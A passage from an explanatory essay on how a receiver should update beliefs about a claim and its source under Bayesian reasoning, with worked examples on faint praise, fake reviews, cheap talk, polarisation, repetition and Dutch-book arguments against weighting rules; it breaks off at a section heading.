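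The effect can also occur when nobody is obviously trying to persuade. NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013) describes a study by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, in which people rated the chance that Republicans would win the US House of Representatives in 2010. Those who first read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate put it at 56.3 out of 100, compared with 64.8 for those who read nothing. A separate group agreed that the endorsement favoured the Republicans. Fernbach and colleagues think people focused on the one weak cause they had read about and neglected the others. That is a mistake, whereas the juror's drop in belief may be reasonable because it rests on an inference about the prosecutor.

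### What a reference leaves out

A letter of reference works much the same way. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, imagine a maths teacher who supports a pupil's application to study mathematics by writing that he is punctual and polite. Both qualities are good, but the reader expected to hear about his maths.

On this view, when a letter praises a pupil's punctuality but doesn't mention his ability, the omission is itself evidence. A referee can say that the pupil is able, say that he is not, or say nothing about it. Silence lowers the reader's belief that he is able whenever it is less probable for an able pupil than for a weak one. Suppose a teacher fails to mention ability in 20% of letters for able pupils and 80% of letters for weak ones. A reader whose belief began at 0.6 should lower it to 0.27. If punctuality is slightly more common among able pupils, with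 a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the praise raises that belief only to 0.29.

To test this, Harris and colleagues gave 95 students at Cardiff University a fictional application from a James Driver. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place to study mathematics, read a reference, and rated him again. Two groups read a weak reference, which said he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". In one group it came from his maths teacher, and in the other from a personal tutor who met him once a term. A third group read strong praise of his mathematical ability from the teacher, followed by the weak remark.

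When the weak remark was all the teacher wrote, it lowered James's ratings, which had averaged about 58. The same remark from the tutor had no reliable effect, presumably because a tutor who hardly knows a pupil wouldn't mention his maths whether it was good or bad. When the remark followed the teacher's strong praise, it raised the ratings slightly. This last result counts against the idea that people average the arguments they hear, because averaging in a weak argument after a strong one should have lowered the ratings.

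The students also estimated how likely the referee was to mention James's ability, or to stay silent, if he was able and if he was not. Their answers support the theory less than they first appear to. Of 62 students who had read only the weak remark, 58 gave estimates that implied their rating should fall. These 58 must include most of those who read the tutor's letter, whose ratings as a group did not reliably fall. The final ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the ratings that Bayes' rule would give from each student's estimates. That is respectable for predicting individual answers with no adjustable settings, but it leaves much unexplained. In a later article, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), Harris, Corner and Hahn call the inference an implicit argument from ignorance, one that rests on the absence of evidence.

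### Praise that is too good

Very strong praise can raise suspicion too. Bhui and Gershman, in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages*, consider a shopper who sees a product's star rating and wonders whether the reviews are fake. In their model, genuine reviews match the product's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from one to five stars. Fake reviews give five stars 80% of the time and four stars otherwise. The model gives these results:

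| Prior chance of fake reviews | Chance that four stars are fake | Chance that five stars are fake | Expected quality given four stars | Expected quality given five stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 31% | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 25% | 57% | 3.75 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 3.5 | 3.4 |

When fakes are common enough, the shopper should prefer a four-star product to a five-star one. Even then, a five-star rating leaves the shopper's estimate above 3, its value before any reviews. A fake review in this model is uninformative, so the possibility that a review is fake can only move the estimate back towards 3.

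The rating could push the estimate below 3 only if it were evidence of poor quality. If the makers of all one-star and two-star products bought five-star reviews and nobody else did, a product rated five stars would be equally likely to have a quality of one, two or five, and its expected quality would be 2.7. Bhui and Gershman leave this possibility out of their model but note that it would strengthen any reversal.

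They then asked people to imagine buying earbuds online and analysed the answers of 852 of them. Each person said how three, four or five stars would affect their willingness to buy, on a scale from −100 to 100, and how likely the reviews were to be fake or biased. They answered again after learning that the website selling the earbuds also made them. Each extra star raised willingness to buy by about 29 points before they learned this and by only about 20 afterwards. The estimated chance that the reviews were fake or biased rose by about 10 points per star before, and by 13 or 14 afterwards. Those whose suspicion grew most also tended to discount the stars most.

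Most participants still preferred more stars. When the retailer made the product, only 142 participants, or 17%, reacted negatively to a higher rating at some point on the scale. The experiment is good evidence that people discount glowing reviews from an interested party, and it shows that a minority sometimes count a higher rating against the product.

Bhui and Gershman found that the same reasoning can help a sender who admits a weakness. They based another experiment on a 1960s slogan of the car rental company Avis, "We're No. 2—that means we try harder". In a fictional market where the richer company could buy more advertising, 65% of people said a similar message made them more likely to choose the smaller company, compared with 55% when both companies advertised about equally. If advertising can explain the leader's popularity, being second is weaker evidence of poor quality.

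### A source that expects the correction

All these calculations assume that the source doesn't adjust to the receiver. But if an estate agent learns that buyers subtract £5,000 from every valuation, the agent can add £10,000. Similarly, Barnett and colleagues raise the possibility that speakers avoid their strongest argument to look neutral.

Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and the receiver cannot check them. In the standard model, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, the sender knows a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to act on the true number, but the sender wants the receiver to act on a number that is higher by a fixed amount b. Each knows what the other wants. The question is which messages can keep their meaning when neither side has a reason to change its behaviour.

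The receiver can't rely on exact figures, because a sender whose figures were believed would always add b, but vague messages can sometimes be informative. If b is 0.1, the sender can say "low" when the number is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The receiver then acts on the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the number is exactly 0.3, the sender would like the receiver to act on 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Below 0.3 the sender prefers 0.15, and above it 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. Without a message the receiver would have acted on 0.5, so "low" changes its action much more than "high" does. Once b reaches 0.25, their interests are too far apart for any message to be informative, and the receiver should ignore the sender.

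Asking why the sender chose the message shows why a liar would not always reverse the truth. Suppose an angler wants a rival to go to the empty bank. The angler will name that bank as long as the rival believes it. If the rival starts doing the opposite, this works only until the angler notices and starts naming the bank with the fish. The rival can exploit any pattern in what the angler says, so when the fish are equally likely to be at either bank, the only stable outcome is for the angler's words to be unrelated to where the fish are. The rival should then keep their prior.

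The theory of disclosure covers evidence that the sender can withhold but cannot fake. Suppose restaurants receive hygiene scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and can choose whether to display them in their windows. A restaurant with a 5 will display it. If diners then assume that a restaurant with a blank window has the average remaining score, 2.5, restaurants with a 3 or 4 gain by displaying theirs. That leaves the 1s and 2s, whose average is 1.5, so the 2s display their scores as well. Diners can then infer that a restaurant with a blank window scored 1. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

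Unravelling depends on diners knowing that every restaurant has a score. If some restaurants have never been inspected, a blank window is weaker evidence of a bad score. Similarly, if the chance of a report when the bridge will stay closed were 20% instead of 80%, the campaigner's remark about late projects would raise the probability of H only from 0.7 to 0.74. An honest source may also stay silent because its evidence is costly or confidential. A receiver should therefore draw a strong conclusion from silence only when the source very probably had the evidence, could have shown it and would have wanted to.

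### What the receiver has to know

Critics can object that this view requires even more than the first one, which needs only a few likelihoods. Here the receiver needs a theory of the source's aims, its knowledge and the other messages it could have sent. The receiver may know none of these for an anonymous online account.

Aims are often easier to discover than likelihoods, though. Few people could say how often a salesman praises good and bad products, but nearly everyone knows that he earns a commission. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) tests whether people can reason from such knowledge. In its model, an adviser divides weight between the listener's interests and their own. A larger reward for the adviser better explains the recommendation, which makes the recommendation weaker evidence of what is good for the listener. The reward matters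 less if the adviser cares about the listener.

In the first experiment, 626 people considered recommendations for a credit card, a house and a medicine. The credit card advice, for example, came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. People trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. In the three scenarios, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's average answers across the 16 combinations of adviser and reward ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. In a second experiment, with 555 people, a larger reward *increased* trust when adviser and listener shared it, which a simple rule of distrusting anyone with an incentive would not predict.

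These results are impressive, even though the researchers fitted three parameters to the data. But the model took people's own ratings of the advisers' motives as inputs. The experiments therefore show that people draw sensible conclusions from the motives they attribute to others. They don't show whether people attribute the right motives.

Misjudging a sender's motives can cause large errors. If the buyer's agent is honest, a valuation £3,000 above the asking price should raise the buyer's estimate by £1,500. A buyer who wrongly subtracts £5,000 from the valuation lowers the estimate by £1,000. The error grows with more advice, because random noise averages out over many independent valuations but the mistaken correction does not. A buyer who applied it to a long series of honest agents would become almost certain of a value £5,000 too low. Similarly, a receiver who hears the remark about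 late building projects from a passer-by, and mistakes the passer-by for a well-informed campaigner, will move to 0.92 when the right probability is close to 0.7.

The receiver can limit the damage by admitting uncertainty about the motive. Barnett and colleagues note that a listener can spread probability over different degrees of bias and average the results. Suppose the buyer thinks it equally likely that the agent is honest or overstates by £5,000. After allowing for how well each possibility explains the valuation, the buyer lowers the estimate by about £440. If the buyer instead thinks honesty three times as likely as bias, the estimate rises by about £160. So whether the receiver should move away from the message at all may depend on a judgement about motive that the receiver can make only roughly.

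Too little suspicion leaves the receiver open to a different kind of manipulation. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, describes an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. A listener who assumes the investigator wants to help will take the report as good news about the drug, while one who considers the funding will ask why the investigator said "some". Listeners may not do this reliably. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that later work by Fang and colleagues found that listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit the inferences listeners draw.

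## Should the message change trust in the source?

The receiver uses its view of the source to interpret the message, but the message can also change that view. Someone who hears a speaker say that the Earth is flat will find the claim slightly more likely and the speaker less reliable than before (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019, *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*).

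Conditioning requires both revisions whenever the receiver is unsure about the source, because a single set of probabilities covers the claim and the source together. Most weighting rules instead fix the source's weight before the message arrives. A receiver who uses linear pooling and gives a source a weight of 0.1 does so whether the source says 0.1 or one in a million. (O'Connor and Weatherall's rule lets distrust grow with disagreement, but it looks at two people's existing beliefs, not at what the report says.)

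Fixing trust in a source before hearing its message keeps an agent from discounting whatever it disagrees with, which looks dogmatic. Henderson and Gebharter note that psychologists often blame polarisation on "biased assimilation", in which people's earlier opinions distort how they take in new evidence. Yet it is sometimes right to judge a source by what it says. A person who reads 35 degrees on a thermometer during a snowstorm should conclude that the thermometer is broken.

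### One denial, two opinions of the source

Suppose Ruth gives H a probability of 0.9 and Tom gives it 0.1. Both think the source is a truth-teller with probability 0.3, a liar with probability 0.3, and otherwise a randomiser that tosses a coin. The source denies H.

Ruth thinks a truth-teller had a 0.1 chance of denying H, a liar 0.9 and a randomiser 0.5. She multiplies each chance by the probability she gave that kind of source, which yields 0.03, 0.27 and 0.20, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Tom does the same with his own figures.

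| | Truth-teller | Liar | Randomiser | P(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth before the denial | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Tom before the denial | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ruth after the denial | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Tom after the denial | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Neither changes their mind about H, because both thought the source was equally likely to be a liar or a truth-teller. But Ruth now thinks the source is probably a liar, and Tom thinks it is probably honest.

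The source then asserts G, an unrelated claim that Ruth and Tom each give a probability of 0.5. Ruth thinks the source had a 0.26 chance of asserting G if G is true (0.06 for the truth-teller plus half of 0.40 for the randomiser) and a 0.74 chance if G is false. Her probability for G falls to 0.26, while Tom's rises to 0.74.

Both have conditioned correctly, and they disagree about G only because they already disagreed about H. Someone who saw only their reactions to G might think that one of them was prejudiced. Any good evidence Ruth has for H is also good evidence against the source, but if she is wrong about H, her mistake now also affects her beliefs about a subject on which she had no opinion before.

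### Surprising claims and suspicious ones

An improbable claim is not always a reason to trust a source less. Henderson and Gebharter work this out for the simpler model without liars, in which the source either knows the truth or guesses. For a claim C that a guesser would make with probability a, their result amounts to this:

new odds that the source knows = old odds × P(C) / a

Trust therefore falls only when the receiver's prior probability for the claim is lower than the probability that a guesser would make it. The witness who named John Doe as the lottery winner made a one-in-a-million claim, but a guesser was just as unlikely to name him, so the receiver should trust that witness exactly as much as before. People say that the Earth is flat far more often than the probability of its being flat would justify, so that claim should lower the receiver's trust in the speaker.

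The formula also shows when agreement should not raise trust. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), simulated agents detect lies largely by comparing each statement with their own beliefs. Liars exploit this test by telling their victims a slightly altered version of what the victims already think. A receiver can guard against this by asking what an uninformed flatterer would say. If Ruth thinks that such a flatterer would always tell her H is true, then a is 1, and hearing the source assert H multiplies her odds that it knows anything by 0.9. Her trust should fall slightly, even though she agrees with the source.

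### Whether people revise their trust this way

Collins and colleagues tested this with short texts in which a named person makes a claim. In one text, Michael says that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is either lots to drink, the expected answer, or valium, an unexpected one. Some participants read that Michael was a clinical nurse specialist, and others read that he was a drug addict. They rated his reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading his claim.

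Among 131 people, recruited largely through email lists at Lund University, an expected claim raised the source's rating by an average of 0.45 points and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, expected claims again raised the rating, by 0.51, but unexpected claims lowered it by only 0.20. The 95% interval for that change ran from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so the unexpected claims may have had no effect. The fall may have been smaller because the second group didn't find these claims very surprising. In parallel experiments, people recruited in the same two ways rated how convincing the unexpected claims were before learning who had made them. The average rating was 2.96 at Lund and 4.31 on Mechanical Turk.

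Asking about reliability twice may prompt people to think about it, so a further experiment with 416 people never mentioned it. Participants read that they had overheard Michael make his claim about coughs, and that he later told them a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the second claim, which scored 0.64 points higher when the first had been expected than when it had been unexpected. Most of the gap seems to come from lost trust. Compared with hearing no first claim, hearing an expected one raised the rating by only 0.09, while hearing an unexpected one lowered it by 0.56. By the researchers' own criterion, the evidence for the 0.56 drop was suggestive but not decisive. This is Ruth's reaction to G on a small scale, and it suggests that people carry a judgement about one statement over to the next without prompting.

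In the parallel experiments, Collins and colleagues also asked how a source affects belief. Participants rated a claim, learned who had made it and rated it again. Reliable sources raised the rating by 1.84 points in the first sample and 2.23 in the second, while unreliable ones lowered it by 0.72 and 1.73. Collins and colleagues take the falls as a sign that people sometimes treat a source as anti-reliable. A less dramatic explanation is that people who read a claim with no source may assume that a sensible person made it, and may only withdraw that credit when they learn that it came from a drug addict. In this text, a drug addict also has an obvious reason to recommend valium, so the description of the source changes the likely motive as well as the likely accuracy.

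Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust when several sources report, some of which may share a background. Their results also support Bovens and Hartmann's model. These experiments are fairly good evidence that a message's content changes people's trust in its source in the direction conditioning predicts. They are much weaker evidence on whether people revise their trust by the right amount, because a half-point change on a ten-point scale doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

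### Polarisation without bias

Henderson and Gebharter find that people who revise trust and belief together do not always drift apart when they disagree. In their model, a single report can make two people's trust in the source diverge, but not their beliefs. Their beliefs polarise only if the evidence is mixed and they trusted the sources differently before hearing them.

Alice and Bob, who moved apart after hearing one source support H and another deny it, met both conditions. They would have moved apart even if they had initially agreed about H. Had both started at a probability of 0.5, Alice would have ended at 0.69 and Bob at 0.43. If Alice had started at 0.25 and Bob at 0.75, the same reports would have brought them closer together, to 0.43 and 0.70.

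Henderson and Gebharter also calculate that, with one report on each side and every combination of initial beliefs and levels of trust equally likely, beliefs polarise in at most a quarter of cases. The share reaches a quarter when a guesser is equally likely to support or deny H. It is lower when guessers lean one way or when one side has more reports, and adding evidence equally to both sides never raises it above a quarter. However, real people don't choose whom to trust at random. If supporters of a policy also tend to trust the newspapers that favour it, polarisation will be more common.

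The model fits the best-known experiment on the subject less well. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups came away more convinced of their original view. Henderson and Gebharter admit that their model doesn't readily explain this, because two equally trusted sources cannot make beliefs polarise in the model, and the participants had no reason to trust one study more than the other before reading them.

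### Desperate messages

In *Does More Speech Correct Falsehoods?*, Glaeser and Sunstein (2014) explain polarisation through beliefs about motive. Suppose a newspaper accuses an official of corruption and the official emphatically denies it. Supporters may find the denial reassuring, while critics may think that only a guilty person would protest so much. Glaeser and Sunstein call this asymmetric Bayesianism.

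Their model concerns a leader who has already acted, for example by going to war over weapons an enemy may be hiding, and whose office then announces that the weapons exist. A simple example shows how the announcement can divide its audience. Of 100 leaders who might face this decision, suppose 25 have strong evidence of weapons, and the weapons exist in 90% of those cases. Another 25 have no evidence either way, and the weapons exist in 50% of those cases. The other 50 have evidence against weapons, and the weapons exist in 10% of those cases.

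A supporter starts at 0.7 because they believe this leader would never have gone to war given evidence that the weapons didn't exist, while a critic starts at 0.4 because they think the leader would have gone to war regardless.

Leaders with strong evidence make the announcement because it is easy for them. Leaders with contrary evidence also make it, out of desperation, because events are unlikely to prove them right. Leaders with no evidence stay silent, because inventing some is hard and the weapons may yet turn up. After the announcement, the supporter rules out the leaders with no evidence, and the supporter's probability rises to 0.9. The critic is left with 75 leaders, 50 of them desperate, so the critic's probability falls to 0.37.

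Glaeser and Sunstein show that this works only if some leaders, but not all, would find it worthwhile to invent evidence. The critic must also think that the speaker is probably working for the leader. An independent speaker who talks only when the evidence is good cannot lower anyone's belief, and would raise the critic's to 0.9 in this example. Glaeser and Sunstein therefore recommend "surprising validators", people whom the audience already trusts and would not expect to take that side.

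The model also assumes that listeners are certain of the leader's motives and never revise that view, which Glaeser and Sunstein call its main departure from full rationality. The result depends on this assumption. Suppose a listener instead thinks the supporter and the critic are equally likely to be right about the leader. The announcement is more probable on the critic's view (75 in 100) than on the supporter's (25 in 50), so the listener trusts the leader less after hearing it, and the probability that the critic is right rises from 0.5 to 0.6. But the probability that the weapons exist also rises slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58.

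### Counting the same disagreement twice

Having decided that the source is probably a liar, Ruth may be tempted to reinterpret its denial of H. If she put her new figures for the source into the likelihood ratio, her probability for H would rise from 0.90 to 0.96. If Tom did the same, his would fall from 0.10 to 0.04.

This is double counting. Ruth distrusts the source only because she was already confident in H, so she can't use that distrust to become more confident in H. The correct calculation revises her trust in the source and her confidence in H together, which leaves her confidence in H at 0.90. The participants in the death penalty experiment may have made this mistake, since they judged each study after seeing its result. They would be double counting if they rated a study as poor because they disagreed with its conclusion, and then gave the conclusion less weight because the study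 was poor.

Double counting is an easy mistake when messages arrive one at a time. After the denial, Ruth's beliefs about the source and about H depend on each other. If H is true, the source can't be a truth-teller, and if H is false, it can't be a liar. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2021), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out that simulations usually ignore this link by storing separate figures for the claim and the source, then using both as starting points for the next message. Merdes and colleagues warn that this gives evidence too much or too little weight and makes the result depend on the order in which it arrives.

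If the source denied H twice more, an agent that began like Ruth and used this shortcut would reach 0.99, and one that began like Tom would fall to 0.01. With correct conditioning, they would still be at 0.90 and 0.10.

Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, describe a more extreme case, in which a person gets all their information from one outlet. The person begins 60% confident in a favourable view of the outlet and 40% confident in an unfavourable one. Each new instalment is 80% probable on the favourable view and 20% probable on the unfavourable view. Three updates raise the 60% to 86%, 96% and then 99%, although nobody has checked anything. Asher and Hunter add that the outlet can produce this rise just by repeating itself. Proper conditioning would not allow that, since a repeat provides hardly any new evidence. Their model is more convincing as an account of how people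 with one news source become overconfident than as a criticism of Bayesian reasoning.

### Can correct updating entrench an error?

Avoiding double counting may not be enough to protect a receiver who begins with a false belief. Merdes and colleagues tested the strategy in simulations where each agent heard ten reports from a single source. The agents started with a probability of 0.5 for H and a trust of about two-thirds. Those that revised their trust were about as accurate as those that kept it fixed.

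Neither kind of agent coped with a source that usually reversed the truth, even though one of the models allowed for such sources. An agent that starts out mildly trusting mistakes consistent lies for consistent truths. Telling the agents how often H was true improved their judgement of the source much more than their accuracy about H. When H was nearly always true or nearly always false, they almost ignored the reports.

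These agents used the shortcut that stores separate figures, which may explain some of their errors. It can't explain why they failed to detect the liar, since consistency alone never distinguishes someone who always lies from someone who always tells the truth. Merdes and colleagues also object to the full joint calculation, arguing that it depends entirely on the receiver's initial trust and so isn't really a way of learning whom to trust. That seems too strong, because they consider only sources that report on a single claim. In the full calculation, what the source said about H changed how Ruth responded to G.

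Revising trust can do more harm when agents communicate with each other. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents judging a hypothesis H that was always true. Each agent received some evidence of its own and passed on its opinion once it was confident. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, agents that revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them on average. Some networks of trust-revising agents split into lasting camps because each camp came to treat the other's messages as evidence for its own side.

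Asher and Hunter consider an outlet that always finds a reply to criticism, including by attacking the critic. They prove that no argument can free a follower from the outlet's influence if the follower accepts new ideas only when the outlet doesn't object to them. They identify this assumption about the follower as the weak point in their proof. A follower who gives less weight to attacks from an outlet that attacks everyone can still learn from other sources.

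### Checking the record

Ruth and Tom disagree about the source because they judged it against different opinions of H. They could instead judge it against what turns out to be true. Von Sydow and colleagues call this outcome-based trust and distinguish it from belief-based trust, which rests on how well a source's reports fit what the receiver already thinks. For example, a manufacturer can measure the accuracy of a pregnancy test by finding out later which of the women who took it were pregnant.

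Suppose Ruth and Tom learn for certain that G is true. A liar would not have asserted it, so the source must be a truth-teller or a randomiser, and its earlier denial of H now favours not-H by four to one. Ruth's probability for H falls from 0.90 to 0.69, and Tom's falls from 0.10 to 0.03. If G had turned out to be false, both probabilities would have risen, Ruth's to 0.97 and Tom's to 0.31.

The next table shows what happens if the source makes more claims on unrelated subjects and every one of them proves true.

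| Later claims checked and found true | Ruth's P(H) | Tom's P(H) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.15 |

After five successful checks, Ruth has largely accepted a denial that she first took as a sign of lying. She could revise her early distrust because she had kept track of the reason for it. If she had stored only the verdict "probably a liar", she could not have reinterpreted the denial.

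The checks have to be independent of the belief in dispute. If Ruth checks the source by asking friends who share her view of H, she is still judging it by whether it agrees with her. Von Sydow and colleagues concede that even outcomes need some interpretation, so the line between the two kinds of trust is not perfectly sharp. It is clear enough when the outcome is a pregnancy, but much less clear when the question is whether a government policy worked.

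The claims must also be ones that an uninformed source would often get wrong. A stranger who says that Paris is in France hasn't shown that they are reliable, since someone guessing would say the same. A source that expects to be checked may also lie only when people can't check. An angler who is always right about the weather may still send rivals to a bank with no fish, so the most useful record is of the angler's earlier advice about where to fish.

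## What a rule loses when it departs from conditioning

Ruth could correct her opinion of the source because conditioning linked it to her opinion of H. Weighting rules remove that link to save effort. Allahverdyan and Galstyan think a receiver loses little by this when the message is an attempt at persuasion. They object to how Bayes' rule treats repeated messages and messages the receiver already agrees with, and they consider these faults more serious than its requirement for likelihoods.

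### Hearing the same thing twice

If a source knows the truth with probability 0.1 and otherwise tosses a coin, its denial of H has a likelihood ratio of 1.22 against H and lowers the receiver's probability for H from 0.7 to 0.66. Reusing that ratio for every repetition would lower the probability to 0.04 after twenty denials, the collapse that Allahverdyan and Galstyan object to.

The correct posterior depends on how the source produced the repeats. If it tossed its coin once and then printed a thousand leaflets, every leaflet after the first has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the receiver's credence stays at 0.66.

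Repetition is sometimes evidence. If the source tossed a new coin for every statement, five denials in a row would be unlikely unless it knew the answer, so the probability of H should fall to 0.34. With enough denials, the receiver should become nearly certain that H is false, as it should after many independent laboratory tests.

The behaviour that Allahverdyan and Galstyan prefer looks worse when the source is distrusted, because such a source can win almost complete agreement just by repeating itself. In one example of their rule, a receiver is 98% sure of one of three possibilities, the source is 98% sure of another, and ε is 0.5. The receiver's 0.98 falls to 0.90, 0.73 and 0.56 over the first three hearings, so the third copy of the message lowers the receiver's confidence about twice as much as the first. People may respond to repetition this way, but the third copy contains no new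 information.

### Agreeing with someone who has other evidence

The second objection fails whenever the two parties have different evidence, as the two doctors who ran separate tests do. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) imagine two spectators at a horse race who are each 80% confident that horse A won. If each thinks the other is more likely to report 80% when A won than when it lost, each should become more confident after hearing the other's report.

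The spectators need likelihoods to work out how much more confident to become. Easwaran and colleagues suggest a simple set for a person who reports in round tenths: the chance of reporting q is proportional to q if A won and to 1 − q if it lost. A report of 0.8 has a probability of 8/55 if A won and 2/55 if it lost. The ratio is 4, so the odds on A rise from 4 to 16, and each spectator ends at 0.94. These likelihoods always give the same answer as the multiplicative rule upco. *Combining Expert Judgments* also has the receiver multiply, but for an unknown quantity and an expert whose stated probabilities match how often things happen.

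*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes how multiplying opinions about an objective chance, such as a coin's bias, in effect adds the other person's evidence to the receiver's own. Suppose two people begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each sees three heads in four tosses that the other doesn't see. Both now give heads a probability of 0.67 on the next toss. Together they have seen six heads in eight tosses, which justifies 0.70, so both should raise their probability even though they already agree.

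Allahverdyan and Galstyan are right that if both people had watched the same four tosses, both should stay at 0.67. They also allow an exception. A receiver gives some possibility a probability of 0.1, learns that the situation has changed without learning how, and then meets someone who also says 0.1 and isn't just repeating the receiver's figure. They accept that the receiver should perhaps go below 0.1, because the other person's figure is evidence of which way the situation changed. But the same reasoning applies to any source that knows something the receiver doesn't, whether or not the situation has changed.

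### The propagandist and the bookmaker

Conditioning also puts a limit on what a receiver can expect to believe later. In every situation where H is true, the source says something (or stays silent, which counts as a message). Adding up over the possible messages therefore recovers the prior:

P(H) = P(m₁) × P(H|m₁) + P(m₂) × P(H|m₂) + …

This is why the possible posteriors averaged to the prior under the first view. It also means that if only one message is possible, hearing it must not change the agent's beliefs.

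Suppose the receiver in the bridge example knows that a propagandist will say "0.1" whatever the facts are. Under Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule with ε at 1.2, the receiver will still move from 0.70 to 0.765. It can work this out before the propagandist speaks, and so can anyone else who knows the rule and what the propagandist will say.

A bookmaker can make money from this. Suppose the receiver will buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if H is true, at a price that matches the receiver's probability for H. The bookmaker buys the bet from the receiver for 70p, waits for the speech, and sells it back for 76.5p. The receiver loses 6.5p whether or not H is true, because the two £1 payments cancel if H is true and neither is due if H is false.

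A positive weight fails in the same way, with the trades reversed. Linear pooling with a weight of 0.1 moves the receiver's probability to 0.64, so the bookmaker sells at 70p and buys back at 64p. The next table shows the bookmaker's profit against several of the rules described above.

| Rule | Receiver's price after the speech | Bookmaker's certain profit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, ε = 1.2 | 82p | 12p |
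| Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule, ε = 1.2 | 76.5p | 6.5p |
| Linear pooling, weight 0.1 | 64p | 6p |
| Logarithmic pooling, weight 0.1 | 63.2p | 6.8p |
| Discounting with Dempster's rule, trust 0.1 | 68.2p | 1.8p |
| Credibility-limited revision, source below the threshold | 70p | 0 |
| Conditioning | 70p | 0 |

A defender of weights will say, correctly, that the receiver should give this propagandist a weight of zero. The reason is that the receiver could predict the message, which has little to do with credibility. A scrupulously honest press officer who reads out a statement the receiver has already seen also deserves a weight of zero. A weight based only on the speaker's character doesn't account for how predictable the message is.

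The bookmaker can guarantee a profit even when the message isn't certain in advance. Suppose the receiver starts at 0.70 for H, expects the source to say 0.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2, and gives the source's figure a weight of 0.1. The receiver will end at 0.64 or 0.72, which average 0.656 by its own probabilities. The bookmaker sells the receiver a £1 bet on H for 70p and will buy it back at 64p or 72p. It also pays the receiver 1.6p for a side bet that returns 8p if the source says 0.9, which the receiver considers a fair price. If the source says 0.1, the bookmaker gains 6p on H and loses 1.6p on the side bet. If the source says 0.9, it loses 2p on H and gains 6.4p on the side bet. Either way it makes 4.4p, the difference between 0.70 and 0.656 on a £1 bet.

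David Lewis devised this kind of argument, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *Extended probabilities and their application to statistical inference* proves that negative probabilities are safe from Dutch books, but its definition of a Dutch book uses one set of probabilities at one time. The proof therefore doesn't protect the propagandist's audience, who lose by trading at two prices on an ordinary event.

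Under plain averaging, the receiver expects its posterior to be ε times its prior plus (1 − ε) times the opinion it expects to hear. This equals its prior only if ε is 1 or if it expects the source, on average, to say what it already thinks, which few people expect of a source they distrust.

### When the order of messages should matter

Suppose an undecided receiver gets two letters about the bridge, one from a writer who is certain that H is false and one from a writer who is certain that it is true. Allahverdyan and Galstyan work through this case with ε at 0.5. If the receiver reads the letter against H first, its probability for H falls from 0.5 to 0.37, then rises to 0.527 after the second letter, so it ends slightly on the side of whichever letter it read last. With plain averaging at the same weight, it ends further over, at 0.625. A receiver who conditions, and who thinks the writers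 equally reliable and independent, returns to 0.5 in either order.

Easwaran and colleagues give a similar example for equal weights. A person with credence 0.3 who meets a colleague at 0.5 and then one at 0.8 ends at 0.6. In the opposite order she ends at 0.525, and if she meets both together she ends at 0.533. She could reach 0.533 in either order by counting how many people have already influenced her opinion and giving each new person less weight. But she would have to keep a separate count for every subject she has an opinion on, which removes much of the simplicity that made averaging attractive.

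With sources the receiver barely trusts, the effect is small. Under Allahverdyan and Galstyan's rule, swapping two messages changes the result by roughly (1 − ε)²/4 times the difference between them. For the two letters, that is 0.0025 when ε is 0.9. Strong distrust is another matter. With ε at 3, the undecided receiver ends at 0.28 if it opens the denial first and 0.72 if it opens the denial second, although it distrusts both writers equally. The rule now favours the first message over the last. (Allahverdyan and Galstyan put the switch at 2 + √2, but their own formula puts it at 1 + √2, or about 2.41.)

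They defend the preference for later messages by saying that recent information is usually more relevant to predicting the future. But their model assumes that the facts stay fixed while the receiver listens, so this defence doesn't apply to it. The defence would make sense if the situation were changing, because today's news about the bridge should then replace last week's.

The order in which messages are sent also matters when it affects what a speaker knew. A second expert who disagrees after reading the first one's report provides different evidence from one who never saw it. A retraction has to come after the claim it retracts. Conditioning handles these cases by treating the timing as part of what the receiver learned. Given that information, the receiver's final belief doesn't depend on the order in which it reads the messages.

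### Comparing the message with what the receiver expected

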